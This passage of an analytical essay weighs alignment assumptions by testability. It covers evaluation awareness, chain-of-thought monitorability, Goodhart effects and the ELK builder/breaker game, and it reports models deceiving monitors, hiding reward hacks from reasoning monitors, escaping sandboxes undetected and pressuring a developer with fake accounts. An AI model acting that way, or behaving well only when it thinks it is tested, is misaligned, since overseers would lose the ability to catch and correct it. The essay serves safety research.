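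The standard criticism is that these scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks makes no sense. On an occurrence scale that car manufacturers used widely from 2008, a score of 3 meant about one failure in 100,000 and a score of 6 about one in 500. Moving from 3 to 6 doubles the risk priority number, even though failures are 200 times as frequent. Very different problems can also receive the same number. A dangerous failure with scores of 9, 4 and 6 gets 216, and so does a minor annoyance with scores of 3, 9 and 8.

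In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the US and VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a table. The table lists a high, medium or low priority for action for each combination of scores. Severity matters most, followed by occurrence and then detection. The dangerous failure above gets high priority, and the annoyance gets medium.

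The same handbook separates the two weights. In the main analysis, detection means whether tests would find the problem before production. A supplementary analysis, called monitoring and system response, covers whether the car or its driver would detect a fault on the road soon enough to reach a safe state.

The criticism doesn't apply to the remaining-danger formula as long as its factors really are probabilities. But it applies again if someone rates testability at 7 out of 10 "by feel" and enters 0.3 for the chance of a miss. For most alignment assumptions, people can't yet estimate catch rates well enough to do much better. It might then be more honest to use a table of priorities than to multiply the factors. The table could, for example, give high priority to any load-bearing assumption that is untestable and whose failure would go unnoticed, whatever its probability.

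### Models that recognise tests

For current AI systems, the catch rate depends on whether a model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a small human baseline and 50% for guessing.

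A model that recognises tests is a problem only if it behaves differently in them, and there is evidence that some do. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users, and that the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such awareness itself lowers the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

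OpenAI has published a transcript in which a model was instructed not to use code for its calculations. The model considered that nobody might know if it did, then realised that anyone inspecting the conversation could see the code, and decided to follow the instructions. A test of obedience would record a success, although the reasoning suggests that the model's obedience depended on whether anyone could see the code.

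Models in late 2026 very often consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Testers can therefore rarely assume that the model took the situation at face value. This doesn't mean that 96% of the results are useless, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it.

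Even the experts closest to the evidence disagree about what good test results mean. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being evaluated. Better training would mean that P(false) has gone down, but if the models recognised the evaluation, the improved results are a reason for concern because P(tests miss it) has gone up.

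The incident also shows that the opposite mistake is possible, where a model takes a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its real targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

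Recognition also limits how much developers can gain by running more tests. Suppose a single test catches a misaligned model 20% of the time if the model doesn't recognise it. Twenty independent tests would then catch about 99% of such models. But if there is a 75% chance that a misaligned model recognises every test of this kind and behaves well in all of them, the twenty tests would catch only about 25%, and more tests of the same kind couldn't raise the figure above 25%. Even if the model passed every test, the chance that assumption A is false would fall only from 30% to about 24%. To do better, developers need a different kind of evidence, or tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

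### Whether reasoning stays visible

Whether overseers would notice a failed assumption depends heavily on what they can see. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and developers use a second AI system to check it for signs of bad intentions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the broader term monitorability, which it defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

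Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model has to write down its important thoughts and doesn't control what the text reveals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) recommended the technique but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, the second condition looked fairly safe because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning. By November, OpenAI researchers had found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. They concluded that models would become harder to monitor this way as they became more intelligent.

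The reassuring result may not have held for every model in use at the time. Cheng (2026), in a series of forum comments titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, more than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. If Cheng is right, developers had a false assumption about a public model and found out only because somebody later invented the right test.

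AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 gives figures for three of the experiments.

AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but a change this large means a monitor can miss far more thinking than before.

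In the second experiment, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment does not estimate how often models would hide something without being told to.

In the third, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a system can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

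The 0.45 is the share of all attempts that ended in an undetected escape, so it is not P(not noticed in time). The formula needs undetected escapes as a share of all escapes, which leaves out failed attempts. If a monitor missed every escape and the other 55% of attempts failed, the reported figure would still be 45%, but P(not noticed in time) would be 1.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

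The assumption that the reasoning stays visible is unusual because its failure harms nobody directly but makes other failures harder to notice. Suppose a method has five other assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false and getting past the tests. If a monitor that reads the reasoning detects 90% of failures in time, the total remaining danger is 5 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.05. If the reasoning becomes uninformative and the monitor detects only 30%, the total is 5 × 0.10 × 0.70, or 0.35. The danger is seven times as large, even though no test result has changed and none of the five assumptions has become less likely to be true. Visible reasoning is therefore load-bearing in RAND's sense. It belongs in the third factor of the other assumptions, the chance that a failure isn't noticed in time, which a bare count of assumptions doesn't include.

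### A training run that made shortcuts harder to see

Google has described a small but well-measured case of silent failure. Models sometimes earn a high score in training by a shortcut, such as satisfying a program's tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any product. Cheng quotes the main results from Google's safety documentation:

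| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The assumption that a model which takes shortcuts will discuss them failed. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking fast, when it was growing. A monitor that flagged every mention of a shortcut would have caught almost 89% of shortcuts at the start and about 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2).

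Training can change many things at once, so Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking, although it comes from only two runs and may not hold to the same degree in larger runs.

Google found the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. The failure was silent for one signal and visible in another, so noticeability depends on everything the overseers look at. The solutions could serve as a check here because researchers know what shortcuts look like in them. For a proof or program that nobody can follow, there might be no second signal. The case also makes the extreme retraining example less far-fetched, since developers who penalise whatever their monitor flags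 are training the model to avoid the flag. (A capable system might also find such gaps without anyone rewarding it for doing so.)

### Easy assumptions and decisive ones

One objection to weighting by testability is that it rewards the wrong work. Researchers tend to test what is easy to test, so a method might have a long record of successful checks on minor assumptions but no checks on the assumption that decides whether it is safe. A score that gives credit for testing would rank that method first.

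Whether this happens depends on how the score uses testability. Suppose method X has four minor assumptions and one decisive assumption. Each minor assumption has a 10% chance of being false, tests catch 95% of false cases, and overseers notice half of the cases that tests miss. The decisive assumption has a 30% chance of being false, it can't be tested, and overseers wouldn't notice if it failed. Method Y has two assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being false. Tests catch 60% of false cases, and overseers notice half of the cases that tests miss.

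| Method | Average catch rate | Total remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| X | 76% | 4 × 0.0025 + 0.30 = 0.31 |
| Y | 60% | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |

The objection is correct about the average, which ranks X first even though X is almost four times as dangerous as Y. X's supporters could improve its average further by listing more assumptions that are easy to check. Ranking by total remaining danger puts Y first, and adding such assumptions can only increase X's total.

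The total also gives researchers better incentives. Raising the catch rate for X's minor assumptions from 95% to 99% would lower its total by 0.008. Finding a way to notice half of the decisive assumption's failures would lower it by 0.15, about nineteen times as much.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. Nobody has tested the decisive assumption, so its 30% is a judgement, and someone who has just read about hundreds of successful tests may well feel more confident about everything. If that person lowers the 30% to 5%, X's total falls to 0.06 and X comes out ahead of Y. The successful tests justify a lower figure only if they would probably have gone differently had the decisive assumption been false. A reward model's agreement with its raters, for example, is almost no evidence that the raters understand what they are rating. Having one person estimate the figures for the untested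 assumptions before seeing any test results would reduce this effect with little extra work.

Both methods may need the decisive assumption. If Y relied on it too, Y's total would rise to 0.38 and X would correctly rank first, because X does better wherever the two differ. But nobody should want to release either method. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell this case from one where both methods are nearly safe, so whoever publishes a ranking should also give each method's total and largest single entry. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risk. For each assumption in such a section, a developer could add which tests would have caught its failure, how often those tests catch known faults, and who would notice if it failed in use.

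## Assumptions that a capable optimizer pushes against

The remaining-danger formula gives each assumption one probability of being false, but for some assumptions that probability depends on how capable the AI system is. Capable optimizers cause this dependence. They are systems or processes that search effectively for outcomes that score well on their objective, including outcomes their designers did not foresee. Training is one such process, and a trained system that makes plans can be another.

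Assumptions differ in what a search like this can change:

| Kind of assumption | Example | What a stronger optimizer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of mathematics or nature | There is no fast way to factor large numbers | Who knows whether it is true |
| Fact about the AI's own behaviour | The reward model scores the system's outputs correctly | Which outputs the system produces |
| Fact about people or institutions that the AI can influence | The operator approves only safe methods | What the people believe and do |

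A fixed probability suits the first kind. Someone who is 95% sure that there is no fast way to factor large numbers has no reason to change that figure because the next model will be larger. But a figure of 95% for the reward model covers only the outputs that people have checked, and a stronger optimizer will produce others. The assumption about the operator can even be true when developers check it and later become false because of something the system does.

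### Rare flaws and systematic search

Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue has an example of how much search matters. A program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, make it misbehave. They are still such a tiny share of the total that a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would need more than 10²²⁸³ years, on average, to hit one.

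A search with good feedback could be very quick. If each step showed which half of the remaining inputs to keep, about 7,640 steps would narrow 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs down to 10¹⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, this would take less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. Real programs rarely give such clear feedback, but there are many levels of feedback between this and none at all.

Coral argues that optimization makes security hard, whether or not there is an enemy, and calls Amber's conclusion that the difficulty comes from facing a clever enemy almost right. Anything that systematically favours unusual outcomes can bring a program into states its designers never imagined. If the program has no bad states, the cleverness of the search makes no difference.

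The example involves two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first, "No bad inputs exist", is false whoever uses the program. The second, "The program will never receive a bad input", is practically certain to hold if inputs arrive at random, but may have almost no chance of holding if something is searching for bad inputs. Years of trouble-free random use support the second assumption only for more random use, and provide almost no evidence about the first.

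### What selection does to a reward model

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. Researchers now speak of Goodhart effects when optimizing an approximate measure of a goal makes the measure less accurate.

Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 ordinary outputs correctly, and gives the remaining one a higher score than any correctly scored output could get. Developers who check it against fresh ratings of 500 random outputs have a 61% chance of finding no errors. They then have the system write several answers to each question, and they keep the one with the highest score.

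| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect because it also moves a system towards whatever scores highly, though it does not choose from a list. Developers would discover the problem if they asked for fresh ratings of the chosen answers instead of random ones, unless those answers also fool the raters.

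Goodhart effects can also be mild. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If an answer scores four points above average, its expected true quality is two points above average. Choosing from more answers still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. The damage is severe when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, because nearly all the top scores then come from errors. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under strong optimization. The size and frequency of its rarest errors matter more, and measuring those takes many examples.

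### Weights that depend on ability

For assumptions about the AI's behaviour, it helps to divide the chance of failure into two factors:

P(failure) = P(a flaw exists) × P(the optimizer finds it, given that it exists)

The chance that a method contains a flaw does not depend on the optimizer's ability, but the chance that the optimizer finds the flaw usually rises with it. Suppose one method has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that any system would find. Another has a 60% chance of containing a flaw so obscure that current systems would find it only 5% of the time. With current systems, the second method has a 3% chance of failing and the first has a 10% chance, so the second is much safer. If later systems find the obscure flaw 90% of the time, the second method's chance of failing rises to 54% while the first's stays at 10%, so the first is safer for those systems.

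Since the second factor can't be more than 1, the probability that a flaw exists is an upper limit on the chance of failure, however capable the system is. Developers who don't know how capable future systems will be could rank methods by this limit, but almost every large program or reward model has some flaw, so most methods would end up close to 1. A more practical option is to publish each probability with the range of capability it covers, and re-estimate it when a system leaves that range.

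Assumptions about people are harder to handle this way. Yudkowsky's rule that an AI system should use only approved methods still relies on the operator's judgement, which the system may be able to influence. Mythos 5 pushed against an assumption of this kind when it used fake accounts to press a developer into approving malicious code. The influence can also be unintentional. If training rewards whatever raters like, a system may learn to flatter them, and their standards could gradually shift towards what it already produces.

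### Attackers who respond to the defence

Risk analysts have argued about a similar problem in counterterrorism. Several methods for deciding how to protect US infrastructure used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. Attackers also adapt to what they learn, so the probability of an attack on a port depends partly on how well that port and others are defended, and analysts can't keep using the same estimate when the defences change.

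Publishing an estimate can make it wrong. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking expects that defenders will be ready for the top two and that the bottom two will probably fail, so he chooses the middle one. The two attacks that the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. Another attacker, who has no idea which attack would work, copies the experts' first choice, so their prediction comes true, as it would have if they had ranked the attacks at random.

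Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 by defending against only one plan, or to 200,000 by defending against both. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to learn beforehand whether a plan would work. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

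| What the attacker can find out | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Chance of a successful attack | Best defence | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60% | Concentrate on B | 60,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 72% | Divide between A and B | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 72% | Divide between A and B | 144,000 |

The success rates of 30% and 60% are the same throughout, but the best defence changes with what the attacker can learn. If the attacker can investigate B and the defender still concentrates on it, the expected number of deaths rises to 180,000. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, because the attacker sometimes gives up. This seems mistaken, because the attacker makes fewer attempts but never wastes one, so successful attacks are more common than when the attacker knows nothing.

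Patience has a similar effect. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough. If each day's chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 99% waits 100 days on average and almost always succeeds. A long quiet period could therefore come from either a harmless system or a patient attacker, and a model that recognises tests could wait until they are over.

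These toy examples show that the formula can give bad advice, but not how often it does so in practice. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. It wrote risk as a function of the three without saying that they should be multiplied, so Cox could accept the framework and still reject the formula. His alternative is a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leads to the least bad response.

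The remaining-danger formula avoids one of Cox's objections because its factors are conditional on each other. But its numbers still apply only to one set of safeguards facing one system. If developers add a monitor for sabotage in code, for example, they should also re-estimate the chance that the system does harm through the advice it gives to staff.

### When facts of mathematics turn out to be false

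A fixed probability can still be badly wrong, even for a mathematical assumption. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. For decades, researchers found only tiny improvements. Many came to believe that no method could reduce either exponent by any fixed amount, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

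Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows how to solve 3SUM in about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps and APSP in about *n* to the power 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and later checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

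The two hypotheses failed together because both problems reduce to a third, finding which edges of a sparse network belong to a triangle. If either hypothesis had been true, the triangle problem would have been hard, so assuming only that it was hard looked safer. Many specialists regarded it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude's algorithm quickly solves a lopsided version of it by adapting a 1982 method for multiplying matrices and skipping every operation that isn't needed to compute the required entries. The known reductions, with small changes, then gave fast algorithms for the other two problems. A list of assumptions that included all three hardness claims would have counted them separately, even though one idea refuted them all.

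About two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down why he believed the hypotheses, and he published that draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He cited many people's failed attempts to find faster methods, and his own opinion. He also believed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with *n* variables, requires time that grows exponentially in *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported on 28 October that OpenAI had announced a proof that this is false too. Of the four hardness assumptions that Gasarch counts among his favourites, three are now refuted and one proved. These four are not a fair sample of all such assumptions, because the refutations prompted him to publish the draft.

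Experts also had trouble predicting which assumptions would fall next. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their technique did not seem to work for the strong exponential time hypothesis, or for versions of 3SUM with four or more numbers, and said only that these might require other techniques. Later the same month, the proof against the exponential time hypothesis also refuted the strong version. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd number of terms. They also found another fast 3SUM algorithm, which takes only about five pages and uses fairly simple subtraction tricks.

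A five-page solution suggests that decades of failed attempts were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that a problem is hard. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding a fast method, had one existed, their failure should raise this figure to 91%. If that chance was 30%, the figure should rise only to 59%. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they had tried approaches like Claude's with other algebraic identities, without success.

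The hypotheses were already false before Claude, a capable optimizer, found this out. More capable AI systems don't make such an assumption more likely to be false, but they do make it more likely that somebody can exploit it. In this respect, a mathematical assumption resembles the program with rare bad inputs, where the danger from an existing flaw depended on who could find it.

An AI system may find a flaw before its overseers learn of it. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the weaknesses in deployed cryptography because they were deliberately testing their models' cryptographic abilities. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the details, and moved up the deadline for replacing their own affected cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a system discovered a comparable weakness while working on something else, its developers might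 learn of it only if the system reported it or a monitor detected it.

A false assumption can also do little damage. For 3SUM on a million numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. A security argument that only needed 3SUM to take at least *n* to the power 1.5 steps would still hold. Gasarch suggests this weaker conjecture as a replacement, though an AI system could refute it too. Assumptions with such a margin are usually better than ones that claim the best known method is exactly optimal.

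### Whether training contains an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, and others object that comparisons with security do not fit ordinary training. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers concentrate on the remaining 1%. Users do try to trick models into bad behaviour, but models don't try to trick themselves, and training involves no such attacker. If a method gives models good values 99% of the time, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) will not adapt to defeat it.

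Pope also thinks that perfect robustness is the wrong standard. Torture or extreme exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. It matters more whether a person or an AI system avoids the situations that would corrupt it. Pope accepts that a serious enough failure would create an adversarial AI system, but that system doesn't exist yet, so it can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it.

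Pope's argument is strong if the 99% figure means that 99 out of 100 trained models are safe in every situation. A developer who trains one model then takes a 1% risk, and no process is selecting for an unsafe one. The argument is weak if the figure means that a single model behaves well in 99% of situations, because its users or its own search for high-scoring plans may lead it into the other 1% much more often than one time in a hundred.

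Defenders of the comparison reply that pressure on an assumption does not require an enemy. If the assumption is true, it will hold however capable the system is. But if it is false, and a system that learns better is more likely to discover behaviour that the assumption ruled out, the developers would be safer with a less capable system. Their own training process then works against them, even though nothing in it intends to harm them. For example, if they reward code in which they can find no vulnerabilities, they will also reward code whose vulnerabilities they can't find. The better the system is at programming, the more such code it can write.

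Selection can produce unintended results without an adversary, as a well-known case in biology shows. In the 1970s, Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of flour beetles that had few adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. All of these changes kept the number of adults down, which was the only thing Wade had selected for.

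The reply does not apply to every assumption. A false assumption can cause a reactor to melt down even though the reactor understands nothing, so the danger may have little to do with learning. A capable system might also notice that an assumption is false and tell its developers. Some false assumptions become less harmful as ability grows. If developers wrongly assume users will give precise instructions, a more capable system will probably do less damage, because it is better at guessing what people mean. So for each assumption, developers should ask whether a more capable system would make its failure worse. If it would, a fixed probability is misleading, whether or not anyone calls the situation adversarial.

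### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could plant a known error in a reward model and use it to train systems of increasing ability, without telling the systems about the error. If the share of systems that exploit the error rises steadily with ability, training puts pressure on the assumption that the reward model is accurate. If the share stays flat or falls, Pope's view fits the result better, at least for errors of that kind.

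Researchers could also test the contrast between 99% in security and 99% in training by applying a fix that removes 99% of some bad behaviour, then continuing to train for a long time with the fix in place. If Pope is right, the failure rate will stay near its new level, but if training acts like an attacker, failures that the fix doesn't cover should become more common. To test Pope's point about avoiding corruption, researchers could let a trained model choose between tasks and see whether it avoids those in which it is known to behave badly.

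Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is some evidence that pressure on an assumption can arise without an adversary, since nobody wanted the model to hide its shortcuts. The comparison run without the penalty supports Pope's argument, because it suggests that developers can sometimes remove the pressure by changing what they reward. Neither run shows how the effect changes as models become more capable.

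Developers may have to act before the experiments are finished. In computer security, people often demand a working attack before they take a proposed flaw seriously, which filters out idle speculation well. But cryptographers were already holding conferences on protection against quantum computers in 2006, when the most impressive demonstration was a quantum computer that had factored the number 15. Twenty years later, that work gave companies alternatives to switch to when some of the older schemes proved weak.

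## Searching for counterexamples instead of counting

A working attack on a security scheme usually ends any discussion of how many assumptions the scheme makes. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works mostly on theory, tries to find such attacks on alignment methods before anyone builds them. Paul Christiano, who now directs it, described the procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between thinking of a promising training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives its developers and resists correction. He rules the algorithm out if he finds one such story, or one in which the algorithm costs too much to compete with ordinary training.

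Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present this as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what they hope training will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes something bad that training could produce instead.
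5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent, or that training would turn out well after all.

If the breaker's case survives, the builder needs a new strategy. If it doesn't, the breaker needs a new case.

### The diamond in the vault

The report's main example is a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the predicted video still looks fine. But the system could hardly have predicted that video without representing the swap or the tampering internally, and the problem is to train it to report such information.

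The builder first proposes adding a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly about harder scenes.

The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human judges use different Bayesian networks to make inferences. The builder hopes for a reporter that translates the predictor's network into the human one. Training could instead produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that as its answer. The two reporters give the same answers on every training scene, so they get the same score. The simulator reports that the diamond is safe even after tampering that no person could detect.

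In the second round, a human operator controls the vault, tries to fool other people, and supplies the correct answers. Suppose a person could find 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now loses points. The breaker responds with a better imitator that checks for all 100 flaws. This imitator answers perfectly in training but still misses an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

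So the builder uses AI assistants to teach people more science. For this round, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, amplification and similar methods make the assistants as honest and useful as anyone could hope. The breaker answers that a model may acquire some knowledge through training with far fewer resources than people would need to learn it through science. For example, a system that only predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned could then be too expensive for any developer who has to compete.

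In the fourth round, people make whatever changes to their own network most improve its predictions of the video. But the network that predicts best may have no node for "diamond", so people could use it to predict the video and still not know where the diamond is.

The report then tries to penalise dishonest reporters directly. One strategy favours reporters that need only the early part of the predictor's calculation, because the theft happens before any visible sign of it. The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still uncertain, so the dishonest answer is available earlier than the honest one.

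### Assumptions nobody had listed

Each of the first four rounds exposed an assumption that the proposal had not stated:

| Proposal | Assumption exposed by the counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | If an honest reporter and an imitator score equally, training will produce the honest one |
| Let a human operator supply the answers | The AI will not use knowledge that people lack |
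| Teach people with AI assistants | People can learn what the predictor knows at an affordable cost |
| Adopt the best predictive network | The best network keeps familiar concepts such as "diamond" |

The third round would be hard to reproduce with a table like Dung and Mai's. Even if someone removed every cross from the rows for debate and amplification, this proposal would still fail, because the breaker defeated it while granting that those methods work.

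Wording also matters much less here than in a count. Joining ten assumptions with "and" can lower the count, but it removes no counterexamples. The builder gains little by being vague, because the breaker first tries to defeat a whole class of strategies at once, and if that is too hard, the builder has to add detail.

Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) connects the game to Yudkowsky's advice about making few assumptions. In it, the breaker's two jobs are to show that a stated assumption is implausible and to describe a case that fits all the stated assumptions but still ends badly. Weighting the stated assumptions can't do the second job, because the missing assumption isn't on the list yet.

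Demski does suggest a different count, a plan's "safety margin", which is the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one argument for safety survives. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different two, any one assumption can fail, so the margin is 1. Splitting an assumption into smaller ones never lowers the margin, and may raise it if some arguments need only one of the parts, so authors aren't penalized for listing their assumptions in more detail. But the margin doesn't account for assumptions that fail together from a common cause. Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys would have a margin of 6, although a single bug exposes them all. Demski also warns that authors can inflate the margin by accepting weak arguments.

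### A contest for builders

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center paid outsiders to play the builder. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need to specify something new. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

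They grouped about 90% of the entries into families by counterexample. Five of the cases were:

| Strategy | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what really happens | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and invents a story that fits the video | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | The reporter hides information for the second system in its choice of words | Honorable mention |
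| The same, with obvious hidden channels removed | The reporter hides information in details that the video doesn't settle, such as events on the dark side of the moon | Prize |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning | Prize |
| Update an honest reporter in small steps as the predictor grows | The predictor adds a completely different way of making predictions, and imitating people is the simplest way to cover it | Prize |

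The prize-winning strategies have counterexamples too. They did better than the honorable mentions because the breaker needed what the judges called a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" to defeat them. The judges admitted that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

They also found that most entries explored approaches the Center had already considered, and that the entrants' ideas overlapped more than expected, so the 197 proposals contained far fewer than 197 separate ideas. If breakers think as much alike as builders do, surviving a hundred of them is a weaker test of a strategy than surviving a hundred independent attempts to break it.

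### When every method fails

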